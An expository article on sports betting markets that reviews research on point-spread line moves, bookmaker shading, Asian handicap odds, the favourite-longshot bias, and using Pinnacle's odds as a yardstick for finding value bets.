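In football and tennis betting, bookmakers express their forecasts through the odds. The most common bet on American football and basketball has the same odds on both sides, and the forecast is expressed as a point spread, which is a handicap on the stronger team. If Chicago is a 3.5-point favourite over New York, a bet on Chicago wins only if Chicago wins by four points or more. A bet on New York wins if New York wins or loses by three points or fewer. The side that wins the bet "covers" the spread. Both bets usually have the standard American odds of 1.909. If the spread is a whole number and the favourite wins by exactly that many points, everyone gets their stake back.

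Because both sides pay the same, the odds with the margin removed imply that each side has a 50% chance of covering. An accurate spread is therefore the median of the possible results, with the favourite as likely to finish above it as below. If the spread is too high, underdogs cover more than half the time, and backing them is profitable if they cover more than 52.4% of the time. Bookmakers also set a line for the total points in a game, and customers bet "over" or "under".

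### From the opening line to the closing line

The opening line on a National Football League (NFL) game typically appears six days before kick-off, while a National Basketball Association (NBA) line sometimes appears only a few hours before the game. The bookmaker can then move the line, but customers keep the line at which they bet. In the NFL the moves are usually small. In *How Do Markets Function?*, Levitt (2002) counted an average of 1.4 changes in the five days before a game, and 85% of them were by half a point, the smallest possible amount. In 90% of games, Sunday's closing spread was within one point of Tuesday's.

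Early studies found that these moves improved the forecast. Gandar, Dare and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market*, studied NBA spreads and concluded that line changes were large enough to remove the biases in opening lines by the close of betting, which they credited to informed bettors. Gandar, Zuber and Dare (2000), in *The Search for Informed Traders in the Totals Betting Market*, found that the lines for NBA totals also moved in the right direction and by the right amount.

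Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, reached a different conclusion from much more data. A prepublication version covers 117,442 betting lines on 59,592 games played in four American leagues between 1985 and 2013. Moskowitz treated each bet as a security whose value changes. A bet on Chicago at −3.5 gains value if the line moves to −4.5, because new bettors must accept a bigger handicap. The bet therefore has one return between the opening and closing lines, and another between the closing line and the result.

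The test regresses the second return on the first. If line moves are correct on average, the first return doesn't predict the second and the coefficient is 0. If moves are pure noise, the result reverses them completely and the coefficient is −1. A positive coefficient would mean that lines don't move far enough.

| League | Games | Point spread | Winner of game | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
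| NBA (basketball) | 18,681 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.50 |
| NFL (American football) | 7,035 | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| MLB (baseball) | 23,986 | n/a | −0.95 | −0.31 |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 9,890 | n/a | −0.26 | −1.01 |

Every coefficient is negative and statistically significant. On average, NBA spreads moved about twice as far as they should have, so the closing line was about as wrong as the opening line, in the opposite direction. NFL spreads should have moved about two-thirds as far as they did, but their closing lines were still clearly better than their opening lines. This matters to anyone who uses the closing line to judge a bet, because part of a bettor's apparent gain from betting before a move may disappear in the results.

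Moskowitz attributes the reversals to overreaction. Lines tended to move towards teams that had recently done well, and those teams then did worse against the closing line. The effect was stronger early in the season, when less was known about the teams. It was also too small to bet on profitably, since a third of a half-point move is only a sixth of a point and a bettor must win 52.4% of bets to break even.

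Some of the coefficients are hard to believe. Those for baseball winners and hockey totals imply that line moves contained no information, and the −1.32 for NBA winners implies that the lines moved in the wrong direction on average. Errors in the data could produce such coefficients. If a line opened and closed at −5 but the database recorded the close as −6, the data would show a one-point move followed by a one-point reversal. Moskowitz had two databases for point spreads and dropped the few games on which they disagreed, but the prices on winners and totals came from only one. The spread results are therefore probably the most reliable.

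The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because closing lines can be right on average even when individual moves overshoot. Suppose opening lines overrate the favourite by 1.5 points in half of a group of games and by 0.5 points in the other half. Bettors push the line down by two points in the first half and leave it alone in the second. The average error falls from one point at the open to zero at the close, so a test for bias would show that betting removed it. But the lines that moved went half a point too far, and the others should have come down by half a point. In these games, the regression gives a coefficient of −0.5. The studies also cover different periods, since the NBA data in the larger one begin in 1999, after the first Gandar paper appeared.

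*Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* (Simon, 2024) tracked four bookmakers' lines on 3,681 baseball games from opening to closing. The lines were mostly reliable forecasts but did not always improve as the game approached. For weekend day games, the lines at the start were significantly worse than those 90 minutes earlier.

One possible explanation is that casual customers bet late. In *An Analysis of the Last Hour of Betting in the NFL*, Paul and Weinbach found that nearly a quarter of all bets at a group of offshore bookmakers arrived in the final hour. When the favourite's share of bets rose during that hour, betting on the underdog made a statistically significant profit, so the late money did not look informed.

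This explanation requires casual money to move the line, but at one large American bookmaker it apparently doesn't. Dmochowski collected hourly prices and betting shares from DraftKings for about 1,100 baseball games in the summer of 2026. When the home team's share of the money rose by one percentage point, its implied probability moved by no more than a hundredth of a point over the following hours, a change indistinguishable from zero. Customers did respond to prices, and a one-point rise in the home team's implied probability lowered its share of the money by about 0.2 points. The overall balance of bets therefore did not move DraftKings' prices, though news, other bookmakers' lines or a few respected customers may have.

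### Levitt's theory of shading

Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, argued that bookmakers deliberately let customers bet heavily on one side instead of setting the line to balance the bets. In this theory, bookmakers forecast games better than their customers and know which teams the public likes to back. They set the spread slightly against the popular team, a practice known as shading, and accept the unbalanced bets that result.

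Suppose favourites attract 60% of the money at an accurate spread. Suppose also that each time the bookmaker raises the spread enough to cut the favourite's chance of covering by one percentage point, 2.5% of the money switches to the underdog. To balance the money, the bookmaker would have to raise the spread until favourites covered only 46% of the time. It would then earn the usual 4.5% of stakes, and anyone who backed underdogs would win 54% of their bets, enough to make a profit.

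The bookmaker earns the most by setting the spread halfway between the accurate one and the one that would split the money evenly. Favourites then cover 48% of the time but still attract 55% of the money, so the bookmaker earns 4.9% of stakes. People who back underdogs win 52% of their bets, just short of what they need to break even. The theory therefore predicts that closing lines are biased in a known direction, but rarely by enough to make betting profitable.

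Levitt's evidence came from a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001 NFL season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 to try to pick five games a week against the spread, for a share of $71,250 in prizes. They made 19,770 picks on 242 games. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Away favourites attracted 68% of the picks in their games, and home favourites attracted 56%. A bookmaker trying to balance its bets could easily have adjusted the spread for which team was playing at home.

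The shading theory also requires the popular side to lose more than half the time, so lopsided betting alone doesn't prove it. In the contest, entrants won 49.45% of their picks. At the standard price, this would raise a bookmaker's gross profit by 23%, according to Levitt. But all the picks on a team win or lose together, so the sample is effectively 242 games, and the shortfall of 0.55 percentage points from 50% is only about half a standard error.

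A longer record of almost 5,000 games over 21 seasons provides better evidence. Favourites playing away covered the spread only 46.7% of the time. Betting against all of them would have won 53.3% of bets and made a profit of about 1.8% of the money staked. By the theory's logic, bookmakers had set the spreads for these games slightly too large. Levitt also cites research on illegal bookmakers, who shaded their odds against the home team and offered some customers different odds depending on their betting history.

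The contest provided little evidence that any individual could beat the spread. The entrants' results resembled coin tosses, and a good record in earlier weeks did not predict success in the next. This test was weak because many entrants dropped out and Levitt filled in their missing picks with simulated coin tosses, which made skill harder to detect.

### Replies using bookmakers' own figures

Contest picks may differ from real bets because an entrant who has paid a fixed fee risks no extra money on each pick. Paul and Weinbach (2007) made this their main objection in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, and collected the actual division of money at one online bookmaker for all 256 games of the 2006 NFL season. The money was as unevenly divided as the contest picks. Their regression predicts that a three-point favourite will attract 56% of the money at home and 72%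 away, and a seven-point favourite 61% and 77%.

The popular side also did badly that season. In the 103 games where favourites attracted at least 70% of the money, underdogs covered 66 times, or 64%. Betting on every one of those underdogs would have made a profit of 22% on the money staked. Shading alone should produce a much smaller profit, since a bookmaker has no reason to let such a simple rule pay so well. Luck probably explains much of it. Paul and Weinbach mention that home underdogs, Levitt's profitable bet, would have lost heavily in the 2005 season. They suggest that such swings, along with bookmakers' limits on stakes, discourage people from betting against the public on a large scale.

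Basketball gave a different result. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach (2008) used data from four online bookmakers on 3,625 games over three seasons. Favourites attracted 58% of bets on average, measured by number of bets rather than dollars, and playing away raised their share by almost 14 percentage points. Yet underdogs covered the spread only 50.7% of the time, and 52.5% when favourites attracted more than 70% of bets. Neither rate was statistically different from half.

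The NBA bookmakers accepted unbalanced bets without detectably shading their lines. Paul and Weinbach suggest that they tried to set an accurate line and collect their margin over many games. Less casual money is bet on each game than in the NFL, so a shaded line might mainly have attracted professionals. If this is right, efficient point spreads may be better evidence of the bookmakers' forecasting skill than of their customers' combined wisdom.

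Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, objects that Levitt's model lets the bookmaker choose the favourite's probability of covering, when a bookmaker can choose only the spread and the probability also depends on the teams. Humphreys instead assumes that the bookmaker uses the spread to influence the share of money on each side, and that the favourite's chance of covering is a fixed multiple of its share. Balanced betting is most profitable only if that multiple is one, meaning that the public's money matches the true chances. If the multiple is 0.9, the bookmaker profits most with 52.8% of the money on a favourite that covers 47.5% of the time. Underdog bettors would then win 52.5% of the time and make a tiny profit, and nothing in the model prevents this. Humphreys acknowledges that neither model explains how bettors decide.

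Humphreys found significant betting imbalances in nine out of ten NFL games from the 2005 to 2008 seasons, but the spreads were still unbiased forecasts of the final margins. Simulated bookmakers made money from the unbalanced bets, though they earned more than a perfectly balanced book would have in only one season. Underdogs did very well in 2006, so that season looks more like an exception than evidence of a steady policy.

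These studies agree that bookmakers don't balance their bets, but not on whether bookmakers shade their lines. The predicted effect is only a few percentage points, so a season or two of results can't settle the question.

### Splitting the bookmaker's profit into three parts

Levitt's formula uses the favourite's average share of the money and its average chance of covering, which assumes that the two are unrelated from game to game. The replies kept this assumption. If some customers have useful information, however, favourites will attract more money in the games where they go on to cover. Dmochowski derived a formula that allows for this.

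Take a bookmaker that offers decimal odds *d* on both sides of a spread, and count its stakes on each game as one unit. If *Q* is the share of the money on the losing side, the bookmaker pays out *d* for each unit on the winning side, so its profit is

1 − *d*(1 − *Q*).

With half the money on each side, this is the hold, 1 − *d*/2, or 4.5% at odds of 1.909.

The next step is to find the average of *Q*. Let *B* be the share of the money on the favourite, and let *L* equal 1 if the favourite fails to cover and 0 if it covers. The losing share is *B* in the first case and 1 − *B* in the second, which a single expression can cover:

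*Q* = 1 − *B* − *L* + 2*BL*.

Now write the average of *B* as ½ + *λ*, where *λ* is the public's lean towards favourites. Write the average of *L* as ½ + *θ*, where *θ* is the shading, the amount by which the favourite's chance of covering falls short of half. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, *C*, which measures how far the two quantities move together. So the average of *BL* is (½ + *λ*)(½ + *θ*) + *C*. After substitution, the separate *λ* and *θ* terms cancel, and the average losing share is ½ + 2*θλ* + 2*C*. Putting this into the profit formula gives

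expected profit = (1 − *d*/2) + 2*dθλ* + 2*dC*.

The middle term, Levitt's mechanism, is the product of the line's shading and the lean in the public's money, so it adds nothing to the bookmaker's earnings if the line is accurate or the money is balanced. The last term is positive if money tends to go to losing sides and negative if it tends to go to winning sides.

Suppose favourites attract 65% of the money and cover 48% of the time, so that *λ* is 0.15 and *θ* is 0.02. At odds of 1.909, the middle term is 2 × 1.909 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 1.1% of stakes. If betting is unrelated to the results, the bookmaker earns 5.7% instead of 4.5%. Suppose instead that the favourite's share is four percentage points higher in games where it covers than in games where it doesn't. The covariance is −0.52 × 0.48 × 0.04, or about −0.01, and the last term is −3.8%. Total profit falls to 1.9%. The bookmaker loses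 more than three times as much from bettors' slight tendency to back the right side as it gains from shading. For a sharp bookmaker, which accepts skilled customers, the last term is therefore likely to matter much more than the public's taste for favourites.

### The test on baseball

Dmochowski tested the formula on 1,139 Major League Baseball games played between 31 May and 28 August 2026. DraftKings publishes the share of money on each side of its bets, and as Whelan had noticed, its books are almost never balanced. The bets were on the "run line", which resembles a point spread but always gives the underdog 1.5 runs. Because the odds vary with the strength of the teams, each side's share of the money in a balanced book equals its implied probability with the margin removed. The lean is the difference between the actual share and that probability.

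Bettors leaned heavily towards favourites, whose share of the money exceeded their implied probability by 29.6 percentage points at home and 24.5 points away. Yet the bookmaker's average profit was 5.2% of stakes (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 9.4%), close to the 4.4% that balanced books would have earned. Implied probabilities differed from actual results by an average of half a percentage point, well within the range of chance.

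Dmochowski found no link between where customers put their money and which bets won once home favourites were separated from home underdogs. When all games were pooled, the home team attracted 56.4% of the money in games where it lost the bet and 50.6% in games where it won, a highly significant difference. This happened because home teams attract more money when they are favourites, and they also lose the run-line bet more often then, since a favourite has to win by at least two runs. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when combining groups creates a link that exists in none of them. Earlier studies that pooled all their games could contain the same error.

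Early bettors may have been better informed. For home underdogs, customers betting 18 to 24 hours before the game favoured the eventual winners, with a gap of 8.9 points that closed by the start. But this subgroup contained only 256 games, home favourites showed no such pattern, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

The sample is too small to reject Levitt's theory, because the bookmaker's profit on a single game had a standard deviation of 74% of the stakes. With a lean this large, each percentage point of shading against favourites would add 1.35% of stakes to the average profit, so the confidence interval rules out shading of more than 3.7 points. In Levitt's 21 seasons of NFL results, favourites covered about 48% of the time, which amounts to two points of shading. If DraftKings had shaded its baseball odds by as much, its expected profit would have been 7.1%,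 well inside the interval.

In Dmochowski's simulations, a sample of this size was enough to detect five points of shading 88% of the time. By the same arithmetic, detecting two points 80% of the time would take about 5,900 games, or more than two baseball seasons. The sample also does not rule out a link between money and results, since the home team's share of the money could have differed by up to 5.2 points between games it won and games it lost.

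The profit test also can't detect errors unrelated to the public's lean. When the simulated odds were wrong by five points in directions unrelated to where the money was, the test detected the errors only 6% of the time. Comparing the odds directly with the results avoids this problem but is imprecise, since even perfectly calibrated odds could have appeared wrong by up to 9.4 points somewhere in the price range. DraftKings could therefore have made sizeable errors on particular kinds of games without either test revealing them.

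## Two football markets on the same matches

European football's version of the point spread is the Asian handicap, in which the bookmaker takes goals off the stronger team's score before settling the bets. The same matches also have ordinary betting on a home win, a draw or an away win, so researchers can test two sets of odds against each result. Sharp firms take most of their football bets as handicaps, while soft firms dominate home-draw-away betting.

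### How the Asian handicap works

The journalist Joseph Saumarez Smith coined the name "Asian handicap" in 1998 for a kind of betting he had found in Indonesia. At a handicap of −1.5, a bet on the favourite wins if the team wins by two or more goals, and otherwise a bet on its opponent wins. At −1, a one-goal win by the favourite makes the adjusted score level, so everyone gets their stake back. At −1.25, half of each stake goes on the −1 handicap and half on −1.5.

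Suppose the odds at that handicap are 1.90 on the favourite and 2.00 on its opponent. A €100 bet on each side returns the following amounts, including the stake.

| Result | Favourite at −1.25 | Opponent at +1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite wins by two or more | €190 | €0 |
| Favourite wins by one | €50 | €150 |
| Draw, or opponent wins | €0 | €200 |

If the favourite wins by one goal, its backer gets back the €50 staked at −1 and loses the €50 staked at −1.5. The opponent's backer also gets €50 back, and wins the other €50 bet at odds of 2.00. At −0.75, a one-goal win would instead mean that the favourite's backer wins half the bet and gets the other half of the stake refunded.

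Refunds are rare in American football and basketball, but football has so few goals that about 28% of the handicap bets that allow a refund end in one. Asian handicap bookmakers also respond to news and money by changing the odds, while American bookmakers move the spread. The two sides of an Asian handicap bet therefore often have different odds, though the difference is rarely large. In the main study of this market, four-fifths of the odds were between 1.77 and 2.08.

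### From handicap odds to probabilities

That study is *Forecasting soccer matches with betting odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2025). Its sample, as described in the working paper (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023), contains 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues from 2011–12 to 2021–22. The odds are averages of many bookmakers' closing odds from the website Football-Data, which lists one handicap per match, usually the one that makes the contest closest to even.

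A half-goal handicap has two outcomes and two odds, so dividing by the sum gives the probabilities. The −1.25 handicap has three outcomes. Let *S* be the probability that the favourite wins by two or more, *R* the probability that it wins by one, and *W* the probability that it doesn't win. If both bets have the same average return per unit staked, *m*, then

1.90*S* + 0.5*R* = *m*

2.00*W* + 1.5*R* = *m*

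*S* + *R* + *W* = 1.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so Hegarty and Whelan estimated *R* from past results. In matches with handicaps ending in .25, the result that triggers a half refund occurred 29.3% of the time. Using that figure for *R* gives *S* = 43.8%, *W* = 26.9% and *m* = 0.978, an expected loss of 2.2%.

To check this shortcut, they tried to predict refunds in 63,468 matches. Neither the season nor the odds helped, and using only refund rates from earlier seasons gave the same results. But their test did not include the size of the handicap. A draw triggers the half refund at −0.25 and a two-goal win triggers it at −2.25, and these need not be equally likely. The method is therefore more reliable for averages over many matches than for a single match.

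### What the two sets of odds showed

For the home-draw-away market, Hegarty and Whelan calculated each outcome's probability by dividing its inverse odds by the sum of the inverse odds for the match. They then sorted all 252,690 possible bets into ten equal groups by probability. They sorted the handicap bets by the probability of a full payout. The table shows average losses per unit staked for some of the groups.

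| Probability from the odds | Loss on home-draw-away bets | Loss on handicap bets |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 17% | no such bets |
| 26% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| 48% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 63% | 2% | no such bets |

In a regression that allowed for differences between leagues and seasons, the average return per unit staked on home-draw-away bets was 0.058 higher in the third group, 0.094 higher in the fifth and 0.130 higher in the tenth than in the group least likely to win. All three differences were statistically significant. For handicap bets, every coefficient was slightly negative, and only those for the top two groups, −0.018 and −0.025, were significant. If the handicap odds are biased, the bias is small and against the bets most likely to win in full.

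The probabilities gave the same result. In the home-draw-away market, outsiders won less often than the odds implied and favourites more often, and a regression of results on probabilities rejected the slope of one that unbiased odds would have. The handicap odds passed this test, and their predicted and actual average losses were both 3.6%. In the home-draw-away market, the usual margin formula predicted a loss of 6.5%, but equal bets on every outcome lost 7.8%.

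Hegarty and Whelan call the handicap forecasts efficient in the sense that the odds were calibrated and average losses were similar for likely and unlikely bets. They did not test whether information about the teams could have improved the forecasts, so their result leaves open whether a good model could beat the handicap odds.

### Earlier tests and a difference in definition

Giovanni Angelini and Luca De Angelis had already reported a favourite-longshot bias in *Efficiency of online football betting markets* (2019). They used average odds on home and away wins in eleven European leagues and left out draws. Hegarty and Whelan say their own result confirms this on a larger sample. Elaad and colleagues describe the article more cautiously, noting that efficiency varied between leagues and the bias was not significant in the English Premier League.

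Elaad and colleagues found no significant bias in England, using 51 bookmakers' last odds before kick-off on 16,407 matches in the top four divisions. They scored each possible outcome 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then subtracted the probability implied by the odds, without removing the bookmaker's margin. They tested whether this difference depended on the implied probability. A positive coefficient would indicate a favourite-longshot bias. The Premier League coefficient was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.039. The estimates for the Championship and League Two, based on thirteen of the bookmakers, were positive but not significant.

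The two findings are compatible because the researchers define bias differently. Elaad and colleagues count odds as unbiased if the bookmaker adds the same number of percentage points to the probability of every outcome. In the Premier League, it added 1.6 points on average. If it added 1.6 points to every outcome, one with an implied probability of 10% would happen 8.4% of the time, and its backers would lose 16% of their stakes. An outcome at 60% would happen 58.4% of the time, and its backers would lose only 2.7%. Hegarty and Whelan compare losses per unit staked, so by their definition such odds would be strongly biased.

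Adding the margin equally to each outcome would account for most of the pattern in their data too. The average margin in their sample was 6.9%, or 2.3 points for each of the three outcomes. Adding 2.3 points to each probability would produce losses of 15.4%, 8.3%, 4.5% and 3.4% at the four probabilities in the table. The loss per unit staked is the more useful measure for someone choosing a bet, and by that measure the English odds were probably biased as well.

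Gross and Rebeggiani (2018), in *Chance or Ability?*, also judged the market to be close to efficient, using closing odds from fourteen online bookmakers, supplied by the data company Sportradar. None of these studies separately measured the bias in a sharp bookmaker's home-draw-away odds. Angelini and De Angelis, like Hegarty and Whelan, used averages across many firms, most of them soft. Elaad and colleagues' thirteen bookmakers included Pinnacle and SBOBet, but their test for bias pooled all thirteen. We therefore can't assume that Pinnacle's odds share the bias found in average odds, and its home-draw-away odds showed almost none in Grant and colleagues' comparison. The average handicap odds are a better guide to sharp prices, because soft firms largely follow the sharp firms' handicap odds and add a higher margin.

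### Why bets on outsiders cost more

*Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) explains the bias by assuming that people disagree about a team's chances but are right on average, and that they bet only when they expect to at least break even. It does not assume that bettors overrate outsiders.

If Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley, and we ignore the draw, fair odds are 1.25 on City and 5.00 on Burnley. Someone who gives City a 90% chance will accept odds as low as 1.11, which is 11% below the fair odds. Someone who overrates Burnley by the same ten points, at 30%, will accept 3.33, which is 33% below. The same error in percentage points therefore leads people to accept much worse odds on an outsider.

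Demand for bets on outsiders therefore responds less to price. In one of Hegarty and Whelan's examples, the favourite has a 70% chance and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds, half the bettors back each side. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, only 11% still back the favourite, but 33% back the outsider.

A bookmaker without competitors can exploit this. Let *p* be the true probability of an outcome, and let estimates of it be spread evenly between *p* − *s* and *p* + *s*. At decimal odds *O*, everyone whose estimate is above 1/*O* will bet, so the amount staked is proportional to *p* + *s* − 1/*O*. If costs are a share *c* of stakes, the bookmaker's average profit per unit staked is 1 − *c* − *pO*. Total profit is proportional to the product of the two,

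(1 − *c* − *pO*)(*p* + *s* − 1/*O*),

and is highest when

*O* = √[(1 − *c*) / (*p*(*p* + *s*))].

With no costs and a spread of ten percentage points either way, a team with an 80% chance of winning gets odds of 1.18, and its backers lose 6% on average. A team with a 20% chance gets odds of 4.08, and its backers lose 18%.

Competition removes the difference. If one firm takes 18% from people who back outsiders, another can attract them with slightly better odds and still make good money. This continues until every bet covers just the bookmaker's costs and a normal profit. All bets then lose at the same rate. Hurley and McDonough, in *Imperfect Market-Maker Competition, Heterogeneous Expectations, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias in Wagering Markets*, had earlier proposed the same two causes, weak competition and differing expectations.

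To apply the theory to football, Hegarty and Whelan set costs at 2% of stakes and the spread of opinion at six points either way, which reproduces the average margin. At the four probabilities in the table, the formula above gives losses of 17.2%, 10.8%, 6.7% and 5.4%. It fits losses on outsiders well but overstates losses on strong favourites. Adding 2.3 points to every outcome's probability fits about equally well, so the general shape of the losses is weak evidence for the theory.

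Draws provide a better test. In an even match between Arsenal and Chelsea, one person may give Arsenal a 40% chance and another may give Chelsea 40%, but they may agree on the chance of a draw. Because people disagree less about the draw, the theory predicts that bookmakers will offer better odds on it than on a team with a similar chance. When one team is a strong favourite, almost everyone agrees that the outsider won't win, and opinions differ more about the draw, so the prediction reverses. Whelan (2026), in *Applications of the Monopoly Model*, reports both patterns in 151,683 matches played between 2005 and 2025. In the smaller sample, bets on draws returned 2.5 percentage points more than bets on home wins with a similar probability, which a simple preference for long odds would not explain.

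The theory treats home-draw-away betting as a monopoly, although dozens of firms offer it. Hegarty and Whelan defend this by arguing that soft bookmakers limit or ban customers who always take the best price, so competition is weaker than it looks on odds-comparison sites. Weak competition may not be the only cause of the bias, because Whelan has also shown that disagreement among bettors can produce it in a competitive market if bookmakers dislike risk.

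### Shin's insiders

Economists have often attributed the favourite-longshot bias to insiders, citing two of Shin's models. In the 1991 model, a monopoly bookmaker faces insiders who know the result and other customers whose estimates of the favourite's chance are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, whatever the true chance is. Whelan (2023) points out in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* that the bias in this model comes from disagreement among the other customers, not from the insiders. The ratio of the favourite's odds to the outsider's is √[(1 − *p*)/*p*], where *p* is the favourite's chance, so it does not depend on the share of insiders.

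Insiders in this model make the odds worse on both sides because they will bet whatever the odds. If the other customers are right on average, insiders worsen the odds on longshots only very slightly more than the odds on favourites. For a favourite with a 70% chance and opinions spread six percentage points either way, Whelan's formula gives an odds ratio of 0.451 both with no insiders and with 2% insiders, compared with 0.429 for fair odds. Shin's original assumptions give 0.655, a far larger bias than in real odds. Whelan also found that with more than a small share of insiders, the bookmaker would lose money whatever odds it set, so it would stop offering bets.

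In Shin's 1992 model, insiders do cause the bias, but Whelan rejects that version because its ordinary customers ignore the odds.

### How far the handicap result supports the theory

In the lecture *Betting with a Point Spread*, Whelan (2026) attributes the lack of bias in handicap odds to competition among sharp bookmakers. The low average loss of 3.6% supports this view. But the lack of bias is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because handicap betting involves hardly any outsiders.

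The bets in Hegarty and Whelan's 26% group have a 26% chance of a full payout, but many can also win in part. In the −1.25 example, the bet on the opponent has a 26.9% chance of a full win and a 29.3% chance of a half win, so it makes money 56% of the time. A home-draw-away bet with a 26% chance of winning loses 74% of the time. The two bets carry different risks, so comparing their losses does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of the handicap.

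Even a monopolist would show little bias on near-even bets. For example, odds of 1.77 and 2.08 on a half-goal handicap imply chances of 54% and 46% once the margin is removed. At those chances, the monopoly formula gives losses of 6.1% and 6.9%. This 0.8-point difference is slightly smaller than the typical standard error in the handicap regression, so the test could easily have missed it.

The same problem affects a similar comparison in America. Tobias Moskowitz and Kaushik Vasudevan studied 36,609 basketball and American football games and found the bias in bets on the winner but not in point-spread bets. They concluded that some bettors like risk and will accept bad odds to get it. Whelan replies that disagreement among bettors would produce the same result, because both sides of a spread bet have about an even chance. Neither explanation requires the spread market to be more competitive.

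Comparing different bookmakers' odds on the same type of bet avoids the problem. In Grant and colleagues' comparison of home-draw-away odds, the bias was weakest at low-margin Pinnacle and strongest at SBOBet, which had a high margin in that market. This evidence covers only six firms, but it supports the theory more directly than comparing the two markets does.

### Refunds and the price of a handicap bet

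Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Returns on complex bets*, found that handicap odds are inefficient in one respect, because average losses depended on whether a bet could end in a refund. They measured this in the Football-Data sample and in Pinnacle's own odds from 2016 to 2022. The Pinnacle data include several handicaps on each match, so differences between matches can't explain the result. The last column of the table divides the average loss by the share of the stake that was not refunded.

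| Handicap | Average loss, many bookmakers | Average loss, Pinnacle | Loss per unit not refunded, many bookmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number | 3.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Ending in .25 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Ending in .75 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Ending in .5 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The average odds were about 1.92 for all four types of bet, although at the same odds a possible refund lowers the bettor's expected loss. Hegarty and Whelan think bettors judge every handicap by the usual margin formula, which ignores refunds. It would be a coincidence if the average odds were the same because bettors dislike refunds and demand a discount for them.

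They stress that a gap of almost two points at Pinnacle is as large as the profit margins professional syndicates reportedly aim for, but this comparison overstates the gap's importance because it ignores refunds. About 28% of the money staked on a whole-number handicap is refunded, so a €100 bet is in effect a bet of about €72. Refunds reduce a skilled bettor's expected profit as well as an ordinary customer's expected loss. Per euro not refunded, the average bookmaker's whole-number handicaps were no cheaper than the others. At Pinnacle, the same adjustment reduces the gap between whole-number and half-goal handicaps from 1.9 points to about 0.7.

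The refund result also doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. Once Hegarty and Whelan allowed for refunds, the losses they calculated from Pinnacle's odds were within about a tenth of a percentage point of the actual losses for every type of handicap.

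## Pinnacle's odds as a yardstick for bettors

A bettor who trusts Pinnacle's odds can look for another bookmaker offering higher odds than the fair odds Pinnacle's imply, instead of forecasting matches. In *If you can't beat them, join them*, the betting analyst Joseph Buchdahl says he came to this idea after years of building forecasting systems with limited success. He runs Football-Data, the website that supplied Hegarty and Whelan's odds. When he compared the bookmakers in his records, Pinnacle's football odds predicted results best.

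### Buchdahl's method

A bettor removes the margin from Pinnacle's odds to estimate the fair odds, then bets with any other bookmaker whose odds are higher than that estimate. In Buchdahl's example, Pinnacle offers 1.95 on one side of an even contest, so the fair odds are 2.00, and another bookmaker offers 2.10. If the true chance is 50%, each unit staked returns an average of 0.5 × 2.10, or 1.05, for an expected profit of 5%. Unlike an arbitrage, the bet can lose, but such bets come up more often because they need only one bookmaker's odds to be too high.

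Buchdahl considers dividing by the sum too crude and removes the margin with a method that allows for the favourite-longshot bias. He first tested the rule in 2015 on past football odds. It selected nearly 67,000 prices at other bookmakers, with an expected profit of 2.2% of stakes, and backing them all would have made 3.3%. Since August 2015 he has published such bets on his website, counting only those with an expected profit above 2%. After nearly 18,000 bets, the expected profit was 4.0% and the actual profit 3.7%. *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* gives another count of nearly 20,000 bets, with the same expected profit of 4.0% and an actual profit of 3.4%.

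The published record is better evidence than the 2015 test, because Buchdahl fixed the rule before the matches took place. The record is also long enough that luck can't easily explain its profit. The profit on one bet has a standard deviation of about 1 unit at odds of 2.00 and 1.4 at odds of 3.00, so the average profit over 20,000 bets has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. A profit of 3.4% is more than three standard errors above zero and less than one standard error below the expected figure.

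These profits are calculated at published odds, though, and few people could have collected them for long. Buchdahl warns that bookmakers restrict customers who bet this way, and suggests disguising the strategy with small stakes and combined bets. The record also concerns bets against slower bookmakers, so it supports the accuracy of Pinnacle's odds but is not evidence that anyone could beat Pinnacle.

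Buchdahl has an interest in the method's reputation. In both articles, he recommends Pinnacle Odds Dropper, the firm whose website carries them. It sells alerts when Pinnacle's odds fall, so that subscribers can bet elsewhere before other bookmakers react. The bookseller Abbey's also describes him as a regular contributor to Pinnacle, with over 60 pieces.

### An independent test on golf

Data Golf applied the method to odds it had collected since January 2019 on head-to-head and three-player golf bets. It used one bookmaker's odds, with the margin removed, to pick bets at the others. The table shows the results of all bets with a positive expected profit. The DraftKings row combines two groups that Data Golf reported separately.

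| Yardstick | Bets | Expected profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle's closing odds | 4,803 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| DraftKings' closing odds | 8,823 | 3.6% | −4.6% |
| Pinnacle's opening odds | 6,098 | 3.4% | −1.1% |

Pinnacle's closing odds worked nearly as well as they should have as a yardstick. DraftKings' odds were almost useless, although both bookmakers' odds looked well calibrated on a chart. This is the strongest reason to think that the method depends on Pinnacle's accuracy. If it worked only because some bookmakers occasionally offer generous prices, bettors using DraftKings' odds as the yardstick should have found some of those prices too.

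Pinnacle's opening odds were a much weaker yardstick. Random bets on the same golfers would have lost about 5.5%, so the actual result was about halfway between random betting and the expected profit. Data Golf takes such a result to mean that the best forecast would weight Pinnacle and the bookmaker taking the bet roughly equally. For the closing odds, it puts Pinnacle's weight at 95% to 100%.

Even the good result, a 1.8% profit, is imprecise. The 4,803 bets included only 3,435 different ones, because several bookmakers often offered the same bet. The standard error is therefore about 1.7 percentage points, and the profit could be luck. A random bettor would have lost 5% or more, however, and the gap between that loss and the 1.8% profit is very unlikely to be luck.

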